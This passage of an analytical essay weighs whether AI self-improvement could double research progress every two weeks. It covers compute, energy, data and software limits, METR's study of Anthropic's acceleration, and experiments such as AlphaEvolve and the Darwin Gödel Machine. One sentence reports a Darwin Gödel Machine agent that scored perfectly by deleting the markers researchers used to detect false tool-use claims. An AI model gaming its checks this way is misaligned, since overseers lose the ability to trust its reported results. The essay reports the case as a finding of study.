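World AI computing capacity doubles fewer than two times a year, compared with 26 times in the scenario. The rest of the growth would have to come from software or extra AI labour. In the neutral case, where computing power has two-thirds of the weight, cognitive labour would have to double about every five days for total research effort to double every two weeks. If labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, effort can't double much faster than every seven months in the long run, however many AI researchers there are.

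The amount of computing hardware could not double every two weeks for long, because chips need electricity. If AI used 1% of the world's electricity and its demand doubled every two weeks, it would need more than the entire supply after 14 weeks. Either starting from 0.1% or making all the chips ten times as energy-efficient would add less than seven weeks. The supply could not grow much in that time, because power stations take years to build.

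Data centres also need land, permits and local acceptance. Cunningham and colleagues cite press figures showing that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. Such delays matter less if software can improve without new chips, but they matter a lot if progress depends on larger experiments.

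Funding is another limit, because laboratories pay for much of their expansion with outside investment. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the economy may not grow fast enough to sustain that investment. If spending on AI research started at 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed today's total output in just over four years. Falling chip prices would let computing power keep growing for longer than spending, but only large gains in output could support such spending indefinitely.

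### Data as a further input

Training also requires data. If better algorithms let a model learn more from each page of text, a shortage of text matters less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found that most algorithmic progress is of this kind. But they also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages and more carefully prepared examples for later training.

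The difference affects every estimate of *r* for AI software. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that extra computing power can't explain, so they count gains from better data as algorithmic progress. Ho and Whitfill say a software explosion could be less likely if most software progress turns out to come from data quality. Filtering data, for instance, gives a laboratory a one-time gain. They propose experiments that hold the data constant.

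The supply of human text grows slowly because it depends on how many people write and how much they write. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text amounted to about 300 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), and that developers would probably use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens. A training set that started at that size and doubled every two weeks would be as large as the whole stock in less than nine weeks.

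AI systems can write far more text than people can, but a model that learns from its own unchecked writing can get worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. Errors accumulated, and rare material tended to disappear first. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

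This "model collapse" depends on new text replacing the old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that errors kept growing when each generation's synthetic data replaced the original human data, but levelled off when it was added to that data. A laboratory can easily keep its old data and so avoid collapse, but avoiding collapse doesn't mean that a model is learning anything new.

Training on AI output can improve a model when something other than the model checks the output. A computer can mark many mathematics answers and run tests on a program, so a laboratory can use such tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training, which used no worked human solutions, raised one of its models from 15.6% to 71.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The model had first learned from a large amount of ordinary text, so the result doesn't show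 that AI can do without human data altogether.

Success in mathematics and programming may not carry over to fields where nobody can check an answer automatically. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will advance quickly in mathematics, software and games, and more slowly in less self-contained work. AI systems might help design new training tasks, though people have only begun to learn how to make good ones. A badly designed task can reward a model for satisfying the checker without solving the problem, and thousands of such tasks would produce a lot of data of little value.

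Synthetic data also requires computing power, since a model has to produce every attempt and a computer has to check it. If the number of chips is fixed, the flow of checked examples can double every two weeks only if better software halves the computing power needed per example just as often. Synthetic data can therefore relieve the shortage of human text, but producing it leaves less computing power for experiments.

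### How far software could improve

Even with enough data and good substitutes for experiments, software can't become more efficient forever on fixed hardware, because any computation needs some minimum number of steps. Forethought cites a survey in which almost half of the algorithm families studied had become practically no more efficient on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. AI software has so far been among the fast improvers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. At one doubling every two weeks, the same gain would take about 19 weeks.

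The remaining room for improvement is very uncertain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) counts training algorithms, improvements after training, and better use of computing power at answer time as parts of the same software loop, so an estimate of the ceiling has to include gains from all three. The table converts Davidson and Houlden's estimates into the time each gain would take if software doubled every two weeks. The first row shows the gain that would only match human learning, and the other two show the ends of their range for the ceiling.

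| Gain still available | Doublings | Time at one doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 13 | 27 weeks |
| Million-fold | 20 | 40 weeks |
| 10<sup>16</sup>-fold | 53 | about 2 years |

At the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range, software alone could sustain the scenario for less than a year, and at the upper end for about two years. Both figures are on the high side, because growth in their model slows well before software reaches the ceiling. Further increases in AI research would then depend mainly on new hardware.

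## What has been measured in AI laboratories so far

Most estimates of the returns parameter come from years when people did nearly all AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR published more direct evidence from a study of Anthropic, which uses its own models throughout its research. METR investigated whether those models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Most of the staff who worked on the study concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

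### METR's study of Anthropic

The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency gains, computing power and spending on AI agents, and staff survey results. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this list and METR's main findings.

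The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of the evidence comes from models that outsiders have never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models make that explanation harder to believe. Their dates also show that three training runs can finish within about three months, but not how long each run took.

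The size of the acceleration depends on where the analyst places the bend in the trend line. Anthropic had already fitted pairs of straight lines to its scores in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was its newest model. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, because the second line was then based on very few models. METR had more models to work with, but a year is still a short time to establish a new trend.

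METR's staff had thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder and progress depends on growth in computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. The researchers' expectations are therefore unlikely to have biased the study towards this result.

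METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR roughly estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, but stresses how uncertain this is. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, and there were only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The pace of each round of improvement therefore still depends partly on people.

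METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would be a significant bottleneck that stops further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is relevant to the dispute over whether a shortage of experiments would stall the loop, because METR could examine a real laboratory's records instead of factory statistics. But METR changed its view several times as it received more information and is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version. Even if an input is sufficient for twice the old pace of progress, it could run short at ten times the old pace.

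thezvi takes the study to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full RSI may be less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the rate will keep rising. Two straight lines, one steeper than the other, are equally compatible with a single change from one steady pace to another.

### How firm the findings are

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose which of them relied on the removed material, but it acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement much more than would be ideal. Anthropic also denied a small number of METR's requests for data. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret even the unredacted evidence.

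McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defends them by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable defence of secrecy about methods, but it doesn't make the findings easier to verify. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR has some independence from Anthropic because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

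Another weakness is that the index covers only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. Models should improve fastest on the kind of tasks the index covers, because reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check.

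The comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make any later pace look faster. METR also gives reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration: some growth rates had risen again very recently, further automation could add to the speed-up, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The rate of progress had nearly doubled once before, when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI also reports that, in the statistical model that fitted best across three measures of progress, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend about two to three times as fast. A doubled rate alone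 is therefore not evidence of recursive self-improvement. METR's claim about the cause relies on internal records that the public can't see.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges the 80% estimate. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a laboratory also needs chips for experiments. If AI lets researchers try more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to *L*<sup>0.55</sup>*C*<sup>0.45</sup>, where *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power for research. Doubling labour alone then raises progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

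If the company bought those chips because AI had made them more useful, AI deserves some of the credit for the past year's extra hardware too. But better software can't produce chips by itself, so if much of the future acceleration needs extra hardware, the loop can't run much faster than the supply of hardware grows.

Running AI researchers also takes chips. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, says loosely that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. Part of AI's contribution may therefore come from heavier use rather than better models. Efficiency gains can make a fixed stock of chips go further, but a company that has already moved a large share of its chips to running AI researchers can't repeat that move many times.

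Employees' estimates suggest a much larger effect than the index does. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold rise in research labour would make software progress about four times as fast, even without more chips. The measured doubling in speed would need only about a 3.5-fold rise. Either the employees overestimate their gains, or much of the extra output does little to improve the models.

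METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question, say how long people spent answering it, and explain what it thinks the answers mean.

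METR also has experimental evidence that people misjudge this effect. In spring 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each of 246 tasks from their normal work. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but tasks took them about 19% longer with it, relative to their own forecasts. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The error in the developers' estimates is more relevant, because Anthropic's polls depend on the same kind of judgement.

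### What Anthropic has reported about itself

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it did not show how close the estimate was to twofold.

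METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes herself as a reader of this report, went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

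Anthropic's published estimate of the speed-up rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher still because it includes newer, unreleased models. The three figures are successive estimates of much the same trend, so they don't show that the speed-up itself grew from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks.

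Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, so it doubled at least every five or six weeks, faster than almost anything else in this field. But a share can't exceed 100%, so fewer than two doublings remain. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which could bias the result. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year. The last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest, and their difficulty can't be extrapolated from the first quarter of the work.

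Counts of code are a weaker guide. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2025, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also reported that its models succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that the figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares.

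### Systems that improve part of their own machinery

The figures for a whole laboratory mix the effects of people, chips and AI. A few experiments show self-improvement on a smaller scale, where it is clear what the AI changed.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a human-written program and a way to score it automatically. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. The system found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in Gemini's training, which made that operation 23% faster on average. This speedup produced the 1% cut in Gemini's training time that Whitfill and Wu mention.

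Amdahl's law explains the gap between 23% and 1%. The two figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also made one implementation of attention, a common step in language models, up to 32.5% faster, and found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Savings like these are valuable to a company of Google's size, but the scenario would require several of them every day.

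In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, including its tools and the way it manages long tasks. This comes closer to the popular idea of an AI that rewrites itself. The system tests each new agent on programming problems and keeps it in an archive if it works, so later agents can descend from any archived agent, not only the current best. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

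In a run of about two weeks, an agent's score on SWE-bench grew 2.5-fold, to 50%. This is the only experiment described here in which a measure of a self-improving system more than doubled in the time the scenario allows. But a score of 50% can double only once more, and the agent improved only its scaffolding, not the language model inside it. Ord expects improvements to scaffolding to run out soonest. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One of its agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

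The method assumes that an agent that programs better will also be better at improving itself. Wenyi Wang and colleagues tested this assumption later in 2025 with a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They found that an agent's own test score was often a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. Their system therefore chooses which agents to develop by how well those agents' descendants perform, and it found better agents with less computing time. This is a small-scale version of the problem with Chalmers's proportionality thesis. An improved system is not always a proportionately better designer, so a laboratory that selects models only by their scores could choose the wrong ones to build on.

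### AI agents as researchers

All three systems had a program to score their attempts. Research also involves choosing a question, deciding what would count as an answer and judging whether the result is worth anything. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested these abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. A second attempt at one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

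Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. The finding agrees, however, with a larger METR update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

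The first of these tests resembles a step in the loop, because a laboratory needs new tests whenever the old ones become too easy for its models. If AI can write the code for an evaluation but can't tell which evaluation is worth having, people still have to do a slow part of each round. Models have often gone from failing a type of task to doing it well within a year or two, so this limit may not last. But judgement is harder to train than programming, because success takes longer to confirm and people often disagree about it.

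In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a similar gap between tests and ordinary work. He finds that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had predicted from METR's tests. OpenAI's data cover only a few months and one company, but they are useful because they come from tasks that people needed to finish, rather than tasks chosen for being easy to grade.

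### From faster progress to a doubling time

The best-known doubling time in AI is that of METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A model's horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. With later models, the doubling time shortened to about four months.

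If an AI system can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, doubling that length every four months would bring it to 128 hours, or about three working weeks, after a year. Doubling it every two weeks would bring it to about a billion hours, or half a million working years. Nobody could time a person on such a task. METR already has to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks in its updated test, so this measure would stop working within a few months of the scenario's start.

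The Epoch index can't be read in the same way, because its score has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score of 300 would not mean that a model is twice as capable as GPT-5, just as water at 20 °C is not twice as hot as water at 10 °C. A steady rise of 15 points a year therefore has no doubling time. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores are rising about twice as fast describes the slope of the line, not how often the models' abilities double.

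A doubling time requires a quantity that can double, such as training efficiency. If each doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 index points, Anthropic's old pace of 15.5 points a year is equivalent to doubling effective compute every 15 weeks. A pace 1.9 times as fast would mean a doubling every 8 weeks, and METR's confidence interval gives a range of about 5 to 10 weeks. These conversions are rough because they assume Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's. They also include gains from larger training runs.

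One can estimate software progress separately by assuming, as Davidson and Houlden do, that half of past progress came from computing power and that software used to double every three months in their unit. If growth in computing power didn't speed up, software progress must have become about 2.8 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast. Software would then double about once a month. The table compares these estimates with the scenario.

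| What doubles | Doubling time | Compared with two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | about 4 months | 9 times as long |
| Anthropic's effective compute before October 2025, converted from its index | about 15 weeks | 8 times as long |
| Anthropic's effective compute since October 2025, converted from its index | about 8 weeks | 4 times as long |
| Anthropic's software since October 2025, on Davidson and Houlden's assumptions | about 1 month | twice as long |
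| World knowledge | not measured | – |

The last estimate for AI is surprisingly close to two weeks, but it depends the most on assumptions. Nobody has directly measured progress in Davidson and Houlden's unit. If effective compute doubled every two weeks, Epoch AI's index would rise by about 117 points in a year. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154. The scenario would require nearly five times that 24-point gain every year.

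The index is also too imprecise to show a single doubling of training efficiency, which corresponds to only 4.5 points. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro spans nearly 7 points, from about 151.5 to 158.4. Several doublings would have to pass before anyone could be sure that the pace had changed.

None of these measurements counts new knowledge. Test designers usually need to know the right answer already to grade a model, so a higher score mostly shows that AI has caught up with more of what people know. AI has also made discoveries. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dated from 1969. But to calculate a doubling time, someone would have to count such discoveries in the same way at several dates and compare them with everything that people already knew.

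## New knowledge that needs the physical world

Rapidly improving AI would give the rest of science far more reasoning capacity, but how much this sped up discovery would depend on what else each finding requires. In mathematics and parts of computer science, a finding needs only a proof or a calculation, so discovery can go as fast as computers can produce and check them. In materials science and protein design, a computer can suggest a promising material or protein, but someone has to make it and measure what it does. Clinical medicine, ecology, cosmology and much of social science depend on observing processes that faster reasoning doesn't speed up, such as the course of a disease or the regrowth of a forest.

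### Time that AI can't save

Amdahl's law applies to discovery just as it does to the work of an AI laboratory. If a fraction *f* of the original time can't shrink and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

times faster. Even if *s* is infinite, the speed-up is at most 1/*f*. The number of scientific publications would have to grow about 450 times as fast as it has in the past to double every two weeks. If that required researchers to reach each finding 450 times sooner, no more than 1/450 of the original time, or about 0.2%, could stay fixed. In a ten-year project, that is eight days.

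Suppose a drug programme takes ten years and includes one trial that has to follow patients for a year. If AI did everything else instantly, the programme would still take a year, so it would be only ten times as fast. Doing the other nine years of work 450 times as fast would already make the whole programme 9.8 times as fast, so even better AI would add almost nothing.

Large savings on a single step can therefore make little difference to the total. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) relays Anthropic's statement that the drug maker Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the documentation of clinical studies from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, so saving ten weeks shortens the process by less than 2%. Moderna and its government partners settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the release of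 the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after emergency trials, so even an instant design would have saved only two days.

Running many trials at once produces more results, but the first result doesn't arrive any sooner. If companies started twice as many one-year trials every two weeks, the number of results arriving would also double every two weeks from the second year onwards. But by the time the first trial ended, companies would be starting about 67 million trials for each one in the first batch, and none of these new trials could have used results from the earlier ones.

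The trials would also run out of people. If the first batch enrolled 10,000 volunteers and enrolment doubled every two weeks, the batch 40 weeks later would need more people than there are in the world. Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour instead of how long patients live. But they need to know that the early measure predicts the later outcome, and learning that usually takes long trials.

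Some observations can't be made in parallel. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile plans to photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years. AI could analyse each night's images by morning, but it couldn't obtain the tenth year's images any sooner. Knowledge that doubled every two weeks would double about 260 times in those ten years.

### Mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to growing at the speed of computation. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, grouped into 372 families of related papers. An average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include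 a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

By the next day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. These numbers are weak evidence of the overall error rate, because nobody could have read most of the papers carefully in a day.

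Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A formal proof is strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, and that the result is new and worth having.

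Press reports disagree about how much independent support the results had. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes them as confirmed by the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, while International Business Times says the group had not endorsed them. The second account fits better with OpenAI's warning that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. The company also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until others could use the model and repeat the results.

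A correct proof may also add little to what people understand. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

OpenAI announced one disproof of a well-known conjecture in May 2026. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results in August. The company claimed more than 100 solved problems in September and published the 372 families in October. Taken at face value, the number doubled every two or three weeks, which could give the impression that mathematics was already doubling at the scenario's pace.

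However, OpenAI chose which ten results to publish in August, and the October total depended on how many problems it gave its model. If the success rate stayed the same, doubling the number of results every two weeks would require twice as many open problems and twice as much computing power each time. The existing literature runs to several million papers, so 722 more would enlarge it by about 0.02%.

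Producing a proof takes only part of the total time, even when a computer does the checking. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop it, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. If the model produced proofs instantly but formalising and verifying them took as long as before, the whole process would be about six times as fast. Both steps are computation, so both could keep getting faster, which is the main advantage mathematics has over fields that need experiments.

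### Fast searches and slow tests

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a new enzyme system in the genes of viruses. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database of DNA sequences for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents picked out 3,500 of them and narrowed these down to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase.

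Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. The agents' time adds up to about 20,000 hours, or ten working years for one person. As a group, the agents were fast because there were many of them, not because each was quicker than a scientist.

The search did not show what the enzyme system does, and to find out, someone has to make its parts and observe them in a laboratory. The pattern resembles the one behind CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes, but nobody had shown that the new system could edit anything. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, and no peer-reviewed journal had published them.

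Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had not published his findings, but his group had used Anthropic's models for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with the models. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

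Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. It said Claude's key contribution was identifying an array of RNA molecules and an associated protein. Mestre said his group had found the same thing more than a year earlier.

Public evidence doesn't settle whether Mestre's work influenced the model. If he is right about the dates, someone already had the finding, and the AI search only made it public sooner. Counts of AI discoveries could easily include many such cases, because researchers often know things for years before they publish them.

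The search also relied on DNA that other people had already collected from the sea, soil and elsewhere. Science has many backlogs like this, and AI can work through them at computer speed. They could support a burst of discovery, but after that new findings would depend on how fast people or machines could collect new samples.

Protein design shows how AI can get more out of each physical test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The models had little human help after the first prompt. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of their designs worked, but the success rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%.

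The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic puts the typical success rate for designing such proteins at 10–15%. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Mythos Preview reached 40% on one target, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition. The AI did not compete against them directly, since it came later, and the comparison is Anthropic's own. But two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which makes the results more credible than a company's claims about its own benchmarks.

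Those physical tests still took weeks, regardless of the software. The gain from better designs is also limited. If the success rate rose from 12.5% to 100%, the same number of tests would yield eight times as many working proteins. That is three doublings, or six weeks of growth in the scenario. Any further growth would need more tests or faster ones.

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results determine what to try next. One of the best known is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, about 2.4 a day.

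Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic materials prediction and autonomous synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found problems in the automated analysis and thought that many of the samples were versions of known compounds. Although the robots worked quickly, the number of samples they made was a poor measure of how much anyone had learned.

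Laboratories can also learn more from each experiment. In 2025, Delgado-Licona and colleagues at North Carolina State University described a system that measures a chemical reaction continuously as it flows through a tube, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. They reported that it collected at least ten times as much data as the earlier method. At a two-week doubling time, a tenfold gain would keep up with growth for less than seven weeks. After 20 weeks, work that had needed one laboratory would need about a thousand, unless each laboratory had become more productive.

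### A century of progress in a decade

Several authors expect science to speed up greatly despite these delays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which implies a tenfold speed-up (quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024).

Amodei accepts that social obstacles and a shortage of real-world data would hold back even very intelligent systems, but he finds it implausible that such systems would add little. He thinks a large group of brilliant researchers could speed up work on hundreds of problems, especially if they could direct experiments as well as analyse them. He notes that biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. If many discoveries are delayed because nobody has had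 the idea, rather than because experiments take time, more thinking could bring them forward by years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more formal case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They apply the standard growth equation to the whole economy, using productivity to measure technology and setting λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4. This makes *r* about 0.31, so productivity grows by 1.25% a year if research effort grows by 4%, which is their baseline.

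Their estimate of what a century of progress in a decade would require has two parts:

1. Research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at the start to make progress ten times as fast, because λ is below 1.
2. It then has to grow by 40% a year for ten years, or about 29-fold, to keep that pace as ideas get harder to find.

Together, these make a factor of about 620. In the conservative scenario, AI has no software feedback loop and developers can't make training runs any larger, but research effort still grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Productivity would then rise about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

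The table converts these forecasts into doubling times. For biology, it assumes that the number of important discoveries would otherwise double every 20 years, as it did in Price's historical counts for science as a whole.

| Forecast | What doubles | Implied doubling time | Compared with two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 years | Important discoveries | 2 years | 52 times as long |
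| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century in a decade | Productivity | 5.6 years | 145 times as long |
| The same forecast, measured in papers | Scientific publications | 1.7 years | 45 times as long |
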